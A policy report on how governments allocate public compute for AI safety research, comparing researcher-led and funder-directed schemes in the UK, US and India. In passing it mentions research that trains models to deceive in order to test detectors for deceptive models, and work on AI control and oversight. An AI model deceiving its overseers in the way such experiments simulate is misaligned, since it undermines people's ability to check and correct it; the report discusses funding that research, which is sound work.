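# Allocating Public Compute Grants for AI Safety Research: Researcher Demand or Strategic Direction

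## What public compute grants are and what has to be decided

A public compute grant is computing time, or credit to buy it, that a government awards to a researcher or an organisation. Compute is the processing power needed to train, run and study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit AI because they carry out many calculations at once. The usual unit of a grant is the GPU hour, which is one hour's use of one GPU.

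Governments have paid for scientific computing since the first supercomputers, which served weapons laboratories and climate modellers. AI has brought new applicants. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defines "public compute" as any initiative that spends government funds on giving particular groups access to computing. The two programmes most relevant here are the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public AI supercomputers with several access routes, and the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which pools public and donated compute.

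Some of this compute goes to AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals their developers did not intend. Researchers can decide which safety topics receive the compute by applying with their own projects, or the funder can decide by directing it to areas it considers neglected.

The amounts vary enormously. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, awards up to 10,000 GPU hours for use within three months under AIRR's Gateway route, according to its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. That is enough to run four or five chips continuously for the whole period, or all 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, for less than two hours. Applicants to the UK government's 2026 *AI open access call* could ask for 1.4 million GPU hours, enough to run 160 chips continuously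 for a year. Neither award includes money.

### Why researchers outside AI companies apply

Companies hold most of the large machines for AI. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI traced none to academia. It also cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget to rent machines from commercial cloud providers. If the chips were equally powerful, a full Gateway award would roughly double what the typical respondent has, for three months.

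Public compute may also be needed for safety research because companies decide how their own compute is used, and Davies and Vipra warn that safety work may go undone because it does not fit commercial priorities. They add that access to company computers draws researchers out of universities, which leaves fewer people able to assess AI systems independently. Neither point shows that compute is what safety researchers lack most, and studies of academics have reached different conclusions about that.

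### Four kinds of safety research

Safety research covers several activities that need very different amounts of compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and funds safety research, lists its topics in *Our priority research areas* roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Compute needs rise in much the same order.

A theorist might try to prove limits on what a weaker overseer can verify about a stronger system, using tools from fields such as cryptography and complexity theory. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025) lists both fields among AISI's priorities. Such work needs almost no GPU time when done on paper, but that changes once theorists give problems to AI systems. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the same model gets further and can solve harder problems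 when its user pays for more computing.

Other researchers test a company's model through its interface, sending it questions or tasks and studying the replies. The model runs on the company's own chips, and the researcher pays for use. Time on a public supercomputer is of little help to these researchers, because the company does not release the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it elsewhere. Credit with the company does help, but the method still has limits. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that tests confined to a model's replies can mislead, and that companies often replace a model without notice, after which nobody can repeat the experiment.

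Some developers publish their models' weights. Researchers can then study a model's internals, for example by tracing which parts of the network respond to a given idea and seeing what happens when they alter those parts. To do this, they must load the model onto chips they control. The largest open models need many chips, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) reported from interviews that most researchers and start-ups need only small clusters of GPUs. The interviews concerned AI work in general rather than safety research.

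Training models for experiments usually takes the most compute. A team may train a model to deceive, then check whether a test for deceptive models detects it. To learn where an unwanted behavior comes from, a team may train many versions of a model that differ in a single respect, and each version requires another training run.

The form of a grant therefore favours some topics before anyone has chosen between them. GPU hours on a supercomputer suit researchers who train models or study the internals of open ones. They are of almost no use to a group that tests closed models, and a theorist may not bother to apply.

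### Who supplies the compute and who picks the topic

Debates about public compute often treat two separate decisions as one. The first is whether researchers use a publicly owned machine or a commercial cloud that the public pays for. The second is who picks the research topics.

Ho, King and colleagues (2021), in *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a Stanford University blueprint for the NAIRR, separated the question of how to allocate compute from the "make or buy" decision, which is whether the government should build its own machine or buy commercial cloud services. Owning a machine is cheaper if its chips are busy nearly all the time. In one five-year comparison they cite, Amazon's cloud cost 2.73 times as much as Purdue University's own cluster, and Google's cost 5.54 times as much. Buying is quicker, and many researchers already know the commercial software. The blueprint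 proposed doing both, with cloud subsidies so that the programme could start soon and a pilot public machine to test whether the government could provide the same service in the long run.

Ho and colleagues considered three ways to share out the compute: a new grant competition, block grants for universities to divide among their staff, and a basic amount for everyone eligible. They chose to give a basic amount to every academic whose university lets them lead research projects, and added a competition for those who need more. Cost was a large part of the reason, since expert review of every request would have required a review system like those of the big US science funders. Compute Canada, the national computing service, already worked this way, giving all such faculty a base amount, with 15% of them winning more on merit.

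The Stanford scheme uses demand-led allocation, in which researchers choose the topic and the funder supports eligible requests without ranking topics, though it may still turn down weak proposals. Under strategic allocation, the funder chooses priority topics or recipients and directs compute to them. Either rule can be used with either kind of supply.

People tend to associate cloud credits with free choice, and the US programme CloudBank does give researchers a choice. Its awards are in dollars, which they can spend with Amazon, Google, IBM or Microsoft, according to ACCESS's *CloudBank* page. ACCESS is the programme through which US academics get time on public supercomputers, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2025) said that academics would apply for cloud credit in the same way. A compute voucher is a credit of fixed value that its holder spends with approved providers on work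 of the holder's choice. In July 2026 the UK tried a scheme close to this for small firms, offering up to £400,000 of cloud credit per project, but assessors also scored each project's national benefit, according to the UK government's *Cloud access call*.

Cloud credits can also be allocated strategically. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the AI Security Institute (AISI), offers them only for research on keeping AI systems under human control and true to their developers' intentions. The first round totals over £27 million for more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project* page. At the launch, the UK government said Amazon would provide up to £5 million in cloud credits.

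| | Researcher picks the topic (demand-led) | Funder picks the topic (strategic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Public machine** | AIRR Gateway route (UK): up to 10,000 GPU hours | AI open access call (UK, 2026): up to 1.4 million GPU hours, for six priority areas |
| **Commercial cloud** | CloudBank (US): dollar credits for four commercial clouds | The Alignment Project (UK-led): cloud credits for research on AI alignment and control |

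The same public machines can be allocated by strategic direction or by researcher demand. In early 2024, the first call of the NAIRR pilot offered time on public GPU systems with an emphasis on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* named aims such as testing AI systems and making models easier to interpret. The organisers expected an open call to follow that spring, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024).

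Real programmes fit the cells only roughly. Gateway assessors ask how a project supports the government's priorities, so applicants are not wholly free to choose their topic. The AI open access call is open to a wide range of organisations, but its assessors score fit with the six priority areas, which do not include AI safety.

The Alignment Project is only partly strategic. The AI Security Institute (AISI) chose the field and named priorities within it, but applicants proposed their own projects, and AISI encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether their work was in scope. A funder could reserve compute for AI safety as a whole and let researchers choose the topics, or it could reserve compute for a single narrow topic. Both approaches are strategic, but the narrow one relies far more on the funder's judgement.

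### Four families of public compute

The best-known classification of these schemes, by Davies and Vipra, sorts them into four families by how they supply compute. In generalist direct provision, the state pays for large machines that serve many sciences, such as the supercomputers of the US Department of Energy. AI-focused direct provision, which includes AIRR and NAIRR, uses machines designed for AI work. Decentralised provision supports networks of smaller facilities, such as China's municipal data centres. Market-based provision uses subsidies or vouchers to help people buy compute from existing commercial suppliers. Under the Indian government's IndiaAI mission, for example, approved users choose the chips or cloud service they want and then apply for a subsidy.

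Davies and Vipra say market-based provision widens access through existing data centres. Officials do not have to make detailed decisions about hardware, and private firms carry some of the risk. Davies and Vipra rate the approach as effective for small AI companies and for scientific research, but they list more drawbacks than benefits. Public money may simply subsidise the dominant cloud companies and strengthen their hold on the market. The state has less control over the infrastructure and how people use it, and it still depends on foreign suppliers. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees had seen governments become unnecessary intermediaries, subsidising deals between large domestic firms and large foreign ones.

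These judgements rest on documents, two roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, so they are informed opinion, not measured results. Most of the drawbacks also concern how compute is supplied. A voucher scheme that paid only for neglected safety topics would enrich the same cloud companies as one that left the topic open. Davies and Vipra list AI safety research among the uses that AI-focused machines support well, but do not list it under market-based provision. This is a weak reason to prefer those machines, because much safety work runs on interface credits, which a public machine cannot supply.

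### What "neglected" means

The case for strategic allocation depends on there being neglected areas. An area is neglected if an extra GPU hour would do more good there than where most compute now goes. An area may have received little compute, or be unpopular (few people work in it), without being neglected in this sense.

An unpopular field can have all the compute it needs. Suppose that 200 teams study the internals of open models and five work on a mathematical theory of oversight. If the theorists need only laptops, another 100,000 GPU hours would not help them, even if they badly need money for salaries. The crowded field may be the one neglected in compute, if its teams all lack the chips for the experiment that would settle their question. It is also possible that only five theorists remain because everyone else tried the approach and gave it up.

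Some research areas are probably neglected. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, argues that markets favour uses whose value buyers know in advance, which puts exploratory research at a disadvantage against routine commercial work. Allen and Taufer observe that when promotion depends on winning grants, academics may reasonably pursue what is fundable over what they consider most important. Academics can also see what is fundable from a funder's list of priorities, so the list can crowd a field as easily as it fills a gap. To identify neglected areas, a funder needs to estimate what more compute would yield in each, not just count teams or papers, and that estimate is much harder to get.

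### A choice discussed mostly in passing

Hardly anyone has written about this exact choice, so most of the evidence comes from research grants in other fields and from voucher schemes for other goods. Work on compute policy raises it only while discussing other questions. Reuel and colleagues list the fair allocation of public compute as an open problem, but they treat it mainly as a matter of dividing processor time between users. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for public clusters that serve only foundational research, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) calls for tiers of access that put public-interest uses first. In science funding, Allen and Taufer ask how governments can invest heavily in priority fields and still leave room for investigator-driven work, but they leave the question for their colleagues to study.

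*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) has the closest title to this report's, but it models how an AI company, rather than a public funder, should divide its compute between making models more powerful, making them safer and serving customers. It treats safety research as a single share and doesn't divide it into topics. One result is still relevant to public grants. In the cases Gan tested, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also makes AI systems more powerful. This capability spillover probably differs a good deal between safety topics, so a funder that picks topics would have to judge it for each one.

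## How the UK, the US and India allocate public compute

### The UK's turn to strategic allocation

In 2025 ministers announced that the UK would steer more of its public compute towards national goals. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* describes the old system as slow, fragmented and hard for many users to navigate, and criticises it for putting utilisation, the share of a machine's capacity in use, ahead of outcomes. An operator can keep utilisation close to 100% with a steady queue of small jobs, whatever their value. A job that needs a thousand chips at once can lower utilisation, because some chips must stand idle until enough are free. The roadmap gives no figures to support its criticism, so it shows what the government wants but is weak evidence of how much good research the old rules turned away.

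Under the new principles, projects that match national priorities come first, and large programmes come before small ones. Anyone may still apply to AIRR, but the government will not spread capacity thinly. It has also promised faster decisions and kept the power to redirect machines in an emergency, such as a public health threat.

Favouring large programmes is a separate choice from favouring certain topics, since a funder can direct compute to a neglected area and still make many small awards. Favouring large programmes may work against safety research, because most safety researchers need only a small cluster if they resemble the AI researchers interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute.

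The UK government divides AIRR into three tracks. The general track gives short projects to users from universities, companies and the public sector, and is the closest of the three to demand-led allocation. The second track, for "mission-driven" science, allocates compute through themed calls for proposals and usually gives access for longer. The third serves two government bodies, AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies with up to £500 million. Each body decides how to divide its own capacity.

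AISI's guarantee is a reserved share, which is part of a compute budget set aside for a specific purpose or body. AISI will spend it on its own work, such as testing large AI models, attacking them to find their weaknesses and analysing the risks of the most advanced systems. The government did not specify a number of GPU hours when it made the guarantee. It also promised to reserve a portion of AIRR for new kinds of chips and software, but reserved none for safety researchers outside government. This omission will matter more as AIRR grows, and the government plans to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030.

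### What the early calls favoured

Officials had tried a directed call shortly before they published the roadmap. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave university and public-sector groups one week to answer 17 questions. The call covered fundamental AI research (especially AI that controls physical bodies such as robots), biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. A panel of AI researchers judged the answers, and applicants had to show that they were held back by a lack of compute, not a lack of expertise. The call did not list safety, although a safety project could plausibly have entered as fundamental research or national security.

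That became harder in November 2025, when the first mission-driven call offered between 200,000 and 1 million GPU hours per project. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) limited applicants to materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technologies, plus AI systems that make scientific discoveries themselves. It no longer included categories for fundamental AI research and national security. A team studying deceptive models would have had to present its work as a contribution to automated science.

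### The 2026 open access call, step by step

The AI open access call, which closed in July 2026, kept the same six priorities but changed how applicants were judged. The UK government set aside up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine could deliver if every chip ran for a year. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours, so the full budget would cover five projects at the maximum or 160 at the minimum.

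UKRI first checks that an application is eligible and within scope. An academic project must be led by a lecturer or someone of equivalent rank, so most doctoral students and junior researchers cannot lead one. Donated compute can make up any share of a university project's eligible costs, but companies must contribute. For a small firm doing industrial research, the compute can make up at most 70% of those costs, and the firm pays the rest.

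The applicants then review one another's proposals, a method called distributed peer review. Under the UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, each applicant receives up to five proposals and has three to four weeks to rate each from one to five stars, with written comments. Reviewers may not use generative AI. UKRI rejects the application of anyone who misses the deadline or gives consistently low scores without good reason.

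UKRI sorts proposals into pools, each with its own share of the GPU hours, so that applicants never score a proposal that competes with their own. This removes the motive to mark down a rival. The drawback is that a good proposal may fail in a strong pool while a slightly weaker one succeeds in another.

Reviewers assess how well a project fits the priority areas and how credible its expected results are. They also consider its ambition, whether the team has used GPUs before and needs more to make progress, and how it handles ethical questions. The scores place each application in one of three tiers. UKRI then uses partial randomisation, which means choosing by lot among applications that have passed a quality threshold. Top-tier applications get compute first, by lot if there is not enough for all of them. Any remaining compute goes to the middle tier, also by lot, until the budget runs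 out.

Suppose a pool has 1 million GPU hours and its top-tier projects request 700,000 in total. Those projects are funded first and in full, which leaves 300,000 hours. If the middle-tier projects request another 900,000, a draw decides which of them share the remaining hours.

The government has the most control over topics at the start of this process, when officials write the list of priorities. Researchers then do most of the judging, although officials from UKRI and the business department make the final decision. Officials may also pause a project to make room for urgent national work. Reviewers drawn from applicants under the six science priorities would score a safety proposal, and the scoring rules would require them to mark it down for poor fit, however good they thought the research was.

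### How outside safety researchers can get AIRR time

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI but does not decide who uses it. BriCS's *Applying for Access* directs most people to the government and UKRI calls, start-ups to Sovereign AI, and permanent academic staff at the University of Bristol to the university's small allocation. It lists no way for outsiders to apply to AISI for time on the machine. An outside researcher might still use AISI's share by working with its staff, but only if AISI wants to collaborate.

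The Gateway route is the easiest way for most safety researchers to get access to AIRR. UKRI's list of possible topics includes algorithms that can resist adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) and algorithms that can explain their decisions. One member of the delivery team gives each application a light review. UKRI makes awards every fortnight and expects successful applicants to have access about a month after they apply. It uses tiers and lots here too, and gives priority to people who have not used AIRR before.

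Researchers who have used over 90% of a Gateway project's hours can ask once for another 50%, which brings the maximum to 15,000 hours. Training a model on 64 chips would use that up in under ten days. Researchers may submit as many applications as they like, but each must stand alone, so a team cannot get compute for one long experiment by splitting it across several applications.

According to BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, the Rapid Access route offers small and medium-sized organisations up to 20,000 GPU hours, and the next route up, the open access call, starts at 50,000. No UKRI route makes an initial award between those two figures. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists an Innovator route that closed in January 2026 and had offered between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU hours for work that included new algorithms and software tools. Its subject matter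 then moved into the open access call under the heading "AI for scientific discovery".

| Route | Most compute per project | Who can apply | Room for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 GPU hours, plus one 50% top-up | UK researchers in universities, companies and other bodies | Yes: robustness and explanation are among the example topics |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU hours | Small and medium-sized UK organisations | Only as early work on a product |
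| AI open access call (2026) | 1.4 million GPU hours | UK universities, companies and public bodies | Only under one of six science priorities |
| Sovereign AI | 1 million GPU hours | UK start-ups | Only if the unit backs the company |

The figure for start-ups comes from the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. So a company the unit chooses to back can receive a hundred times as much compute as a Gateway award provides.

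A safety researcher who needs 100,000 GPU hours can realistically apply only under the priority area "AI for scientific discovery". It covers new algorithms and software tools, so a method for studying the internals of a model might qualify. It also gives researchers a reason to relabel existing work, describing it in the funder's terms to win a grant without changing the work itself. If they succeed, safety research gets compute from a scheme that wasn't designed to support it, and the project is officially recorded as automated science. Counting awards by priority area would then understate how much AIRR time goes to safety.

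### Cloud credits for small firms

In its July 2026 cloud access call, the UK government planned to support around 20 projects with up to £8 million of credit. Applications were open for one week. Only UK-registered small and medium-sized businesses could apply, which excluded university safety groups, but the rules listed no priority topics. Applicants stated which provider they preferred, and the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, offered engineers to help projects that needed them.

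Assessors scored each application on how it would benefit the UK's strategic position, whether it could lead to a breakthrough and whether the team could deliver it. They also scored additionality, meaning the work that would not have happened without the subsidy. A firm that had already budgeted for the same cloud time should score badly on this, because the credit would replace its own money. The government then aimed for a mix of sectors and firm sizes among the winners.

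If far more firms applied than it could support, the government would filter applications on national benefit and deliverability alone, then hold a ballot. It would not assess breakthroughs or additionality. This would save assessors' time but raise the risk of subsidising work that firms would have paid for themselves.

A ballot would make the scheme's effects easier to measure. Winners and losers would differ only by chance, so a later difference in what they achieved would probably be due to the credits. The government has asked both successful and unsuccessful applicants to take part in surveys and interviews, which this comparison would need. With only about 20 winners, though, the comparison could detect only large effects.

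### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project comes closest to a full strategic scheme for safety research, because it combines money, compute and a research agenda. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one application in 13. The £27 million total averages about £450,000 per project.

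Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) Alignment Project began with a short proposal, stating which AISI research priority it mainly addressed. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists the criteria used to assess proposals: relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then spent four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor", and a panel that did not include the sponsors judged the result. Through its sponsors, AISI therefore helped to shape individual projects as well as choose the field. This could improve weak plans, but it could also draw unusual ones towards ideas that AISI already favoured.

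The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its list of priorities describes some fields in more detail than others largely because its staff and collaborators have worked on them, and it warns readers not to treat the detail as a sign of importance. It also welcomes research questions that aren't on the list and points applicants to similar lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group. These precautions are sensible, but the agenda still began with what a fairly small group of people knew rather than an estimate of where an extra pound or GPU hour would do most good.

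Donors, including companies that build AI, may also have some say in which safety research goes ahead. Under the guidance, each funder in the coalition can review and score applications by its own criteria, and the coalition includes Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI joined later with £5.6 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as stating that its money does not influence how the project selects grants, but that statement does not cover the other funders.

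Amazon's cloud credits supplemented the original fund of more than £15 million, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tailors each package to the project and can include cash for salaries, cloud credits and advice. It also offers API credits, which pay for the use of closed models through their developers' interfaces.

The winning projects show why a flexible package is useful. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI, and can do much of this work on paper. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to test a more predictable way of training models "at meaningful scale", which will take many GPU hours. A scheme that awarded only supercomputer time would have suited the Stanford team but offered the economists little. AISI's announcement doesn't break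 down the awards into cash and compute, so we can't tell from it how much of each the 60 teams needed.

In February 2026 the UK government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that researchers could expect a second round, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) said applications would open that summer. AISI has since closed applications and thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A group that had waited for the second round before planning a large experiment would have lost most of a year. Relying on a single directed fund carries this risk, and the general AIRR routes do not fill the gap for large projects.

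AISI has also run smaller schemes. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Applicants had to propose research that would not otherwise happen, and AISI decided case by case whether to add compute. An earlier programme on risks to society and infrastructure selected 20 projects.

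### The United States: a safety priority that did not last

The US pilot, NAIRR, focused its first call for proposals on safety and later broadened its scope. The National Science Foundation, which leads the pilot, announced the first 35 projects with the Department of Energy in May 2024. The pilot then opened to AI research in general and to other sciences that use AI. Safety researchers could still apply, but they now competed with applicants from all these fields.

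The US emphasized safety in one call rather than reserving a share of compute for it. This helps researchers who are ready when the call opens, but the advantage ends when it closes. A reserved share would have kept some compute for safety in every later round, though that compute might have sat idle or gone to weak projects if there were too few good ones.

The US also supplies compute differently. NAIRR relies partly on donations, so what it can offer depends partly on what technology companies choose to give. In September 2026 the government funded an operations centre to carry the resource beyond its pilot stage. A permanent body could set lasting allocation rules, including a share for safety, which is hard to do in a pilot that runs from one call for proposals to the next.

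### India: a subsidy on the price

India's government approved the IndiaAI mission in March 2024, with a budget of more than ₹10,000 crore (over $1.2 billion). It agrees prices with private suppliers and pays part of the bill, up to 40% in the standard case, instead of awarding free hours on a public machine. Approved users include start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies.

The subsidy leaves users largely free to choose their topic, but they need money of their own to use it. A research group that qualifies for a 40% subsidy must still pay 60% of the cost, whereas an academic with a Gateway award pays nothing for the compute. Paying a share discourages waste, because few people will spend their own budget on chips they do not need. It also favours start-ups with investors over university groups, and probably over safety research, which rarely produces anything to sell.

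The mission handles safety mainly through a separate strand, Safe and Trusted AI. The government sets the strand's themes, such as removing unwanted information from trained models and detecting deepfakes, and selects projects through calls. India thus uses grants to direct safety research but allocates its general compute subsidy largely by demand. A safety team may need to win a grant and separately qualify for subsidised compute.

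### Nvidia's pledge

A private gift may soon supply more compute for UK safety research than any of the public schemes. On 14 October 2026, the AI chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. That averages $50 million a year, more than the whole first round of the Alignment Project. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU hour, it would buy 20 million GPU hours a year, two and a half times the budget of the 2026 open access call.

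The gift is for research on the safety and security of "agentic" AI systems, which carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. NVIDIA names three recipients: the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by Oxford; the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London; and Imperial College London. These three will receive some of the compute, but most of it will go to the wider UK safety and security community.

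The named laboratories do more than safety research. BOLD works on helping AI systems to learn and adapt, and SOFAIR explores new designs for AI models. Both could make AI more capable as well as safer, and the capability gains are hard to separate from the safety work when a donor funds them together. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued when he announced the gift that capability and safety "must advance together".

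Nvidia also has a commercial interest in how researchers use the compute. It will pay for access through British cloud companies in its partner network. The research will cover secure agents, the security of open models and defences against real threats, and some of it will use Nvidia's software for running agents safely. A safety group working on other topics, such as theoretical limits on oversight, may find little it can use.

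Nvidia has yet to agree on the providers, technical design and commercial terms, and did not specify in its announcement who will choose among applicants from the wider community. If Nvidia or a government panel selects projects against the announced themes, the gift will work much like the Alignment Project with a narrower agenda. If every eligible safety researcher can use it, the UK will have a share of compute funded by a chip seller and reserved for safety, and researchers will choose their own topics within it.

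## The case for letting researchers choose

### Knowledge that officials lack

The main reason to let researchers choose their topics is that they know things about their own work that no funder can find out in time. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that matter to a particular decision. Much valuable knowledge concerns one place at one moment, such as knowing that a machine is half idle or that a ship is about to sail with space in its hold. The people who have this knowledge can act on it only if they are free to decide.

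Safety researchers know a lot about the particular circumstances of their own work. One may know that a training run failed for a reason that makes the next attempt promising, that the only student who understands the code leaves in June, or that a newly published model shows the behaviour the group wants to study. Little of this fits on an application form, and some of it is out of date before a panel meets.

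Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. A panel of leading safety researchers may therefore be better than most applicants at judging whether a theory of deception is sound, but it may be worse at judging whether a particular team is ready to test it.

He also held that decentralisation solves only part of the problem, because people need to know how their decisions fit with everyone else's. In a market, they learn this from prices. When a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users everywhere economise without knowing why.

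A compute voucher supplies only some of this information. Its holder sees the price of chips and has a reason to use older, cheaper ones where they will do, because the credit then lasts longer. But the research has no price. If 200 teams already study the internals of open models, another team pays no more to join them, and no rising price attracts researchers to a subject that has too few. So Hayek's argument is good support for letting researchers decide how and when to run their experiments, but much weaker support for letting them decide how much compute each field gets.

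### Polanyi's substitute for prices

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi argued that published results guide scientists as prices guide traders. He compared scientists to helpers assembling a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. If a supervisor assigned the pieces, the whole group would be limited to what one person could see.

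The mechanism works only to the extent that results become public. AI companies keep some of their findings to themselves, and researchers are slow to publish failures, so an outside team may spend its voucher on an experiment that somebody else has already abandoned.

Polanyi's views also give little support to equal vouchers. He wanted grants to favour the most promising scientists and subjects, as judged by scientific opinion, and to be reduced in exhausted fields. A peer-reviewed open call comes closer to that than a fixed credit for everyone. He opposed a central authority that tried to improve on scientists' own judgement.

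In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on state funding for British universities, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the society sent universities a circular that singled out seven new schools of research, but it had almost no effect. Polanyi was Manchester's professor of physical chemistry, yet nobody there told him that the chemistry committee had recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry.

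Polanyi concluded that a central body cannot improve on the growth of science from below. The episode does not fully support that conclusion. He had opposed the exercise from the start. He also mentions no money attached to the recommendations, so universities may have ignored them whether or not the subjects were neglected. A funder with millions of GPU hours to give away would get more attention.

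Polanyi's more fundamental claim was that nobody can steer science towards useful results, because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell for technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. But the example also supports directing research, since the US government built the bomb through one of the most tightly directed research programmes in history. Polanyi accepted that scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency. Someone who believes that dangerous AI systems are close could therefore accept his account of ordinary science and still want to direct the compute.

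### Speed, equipment and variety

Reviewing proposals takes time, and AI models change within months. In 2021 Compute Canada needed about five months and 80 volunteer reviewers to assess 650 requests for extra computing, as Ho and colleagues recount. Small requests can be approved much faster. XSEDE, then the US programme for academic supercomputing, usually approved a starter allocation within two weeks based on an abstract and a CV. Its successor, ACCESS, asks for one page and decides within days, according to Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* (2026). But ACCESS takes its largest requests only twice a year. In 2026 the windows closed at the end of January and July, for awards starting in April and October. If the schedule stays the same, a researcher who has an idea in August must wait until the following April to start.

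Speed is an argument for light review, but funders can review applications lightly without giving researchers a free choice of topic. The UK's Gateway route is quick even though its assessors consider government priorities. A funder could publish a list of neglected areas and approve any sensible small request within them just as quickly.

Paperwork is a heavier burden in a small field, because the people qualified to review proposals would otherwise be doing the research. The US National Science Foundation alone needs nearly 240,000 reviews a year, according to Ho and colleagues. *How to spend 100x more on safety*, a set of notes from the charitable funding platform Manifund, criticizes safety grants as slow and restrictive and calls the system "a command economy".

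A voucher also lets its holder choose the equipment. Commercial clouds offer many combinations of chips and memory at different prices. A voucher that also covered paid access to closed models would serve researchers whom a supercomputer cannot help. But voucher holders may get poor value as individual customers. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) contrasts scientific computing, which is sporadic and depends on short-lived funding, with standard cloud pricing, which suits services that run all the time and earn long-term discounts. A team that wants 64 chips for ten days is a bad fit for that pricing. The government can reduce this problem by negotiating for all holders together, as CloudBank does with bulk purchases.

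Supporters also expect free choice to produce a wider range of approaches, because hundreds of researchers will pursue different ideas, while a panel tends to back what most of its members find plausible. This holds only if researchers choose fairly independently. Those who attend the same conferences and compete for the same jobs may well make similar choices.

### Awkward findings

Good safety research sometimes embarrasses a company or a government. An official who controls the list of topics can keep such work from being funded just by leaving the subject off. Donors can have a similar influence. TIME reported that Nvidia would contribute $30 million to the NAIRR pilot, and a programme that hopes for more gifts has a reason to avoid projects that would upset the donor. If nobody approves topics in advance, officials and donors have no easy opportunity to object to them.

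Ho and colleagues wanted this protection for their basic allocation. They proposed investigating ethical complaints only after the research had begun, and withdrawing access only for clear and serious violations. They chose this high threshold because a government that runs a computing programme could otherwise end up policing academic speech.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked governments to give academics far more computing credit, mainly so that people without a financial stake could check AI companies' claims. Two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI. Academics could use the credits to build open alternatives to commercial systems, test local copies of a model for faults that remote testing misses, run AI systems that search other AI systems for failures, and repeat training runs to check how much compute a company really used. Brundage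 and colleagues did not want to rely on gifts from industry, which depend on a company's finances. They also warned against depending too heavily on one provider, and wanted governments to weigh the credits against other uses of public money.

The credits would make these checks possible, but nobody would have to do them. Universities reward new findings more than repeated ones, so academics with a free choice may spend the credit on something else. Some of the checks have also become infeasible for academics since 2020. A Stanford policy brief quoted by Tech Brew (2025) states that no university can build an AI system on par with industry's, and a modest credit will not change that. The proposal remains most practical for open models and for claims that a team can test on a small scale.

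### A safety research voucher, step by step

No government has issued a voucher for safety research alone, but suppose one did, with a budget of $20 million a year. At $2.50 per GPU hour, the price assumed earlier for Nvidia's gift, that would buy 8 million hours, as many as the UK offered in its 2026 open access call. The government could put $15 million into 600 vouchers of $25,000 each and keep $5 million for larger experiments. Each voucher would buy 10,000 GPU hours, the same as a Gateway award.

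The eligibility rule that Ho and colleagues proposed for basic access takes little work to apply, because universities already vet the academics it admits. But it would exclude safety researchers at non-profits and academic researchers without full-time faculty posts. Ho and colleagues note that the latter made up nearly 60,000 of some 200,000 US academic researchers in 2013. A wider rule could admit anyone with a published safety paper or a sponsor who has one. The government could allow one voucher per person to stop a large group from collecting one for every project. UKRI used a similar rule in a compute call, letting each person lead only one application.

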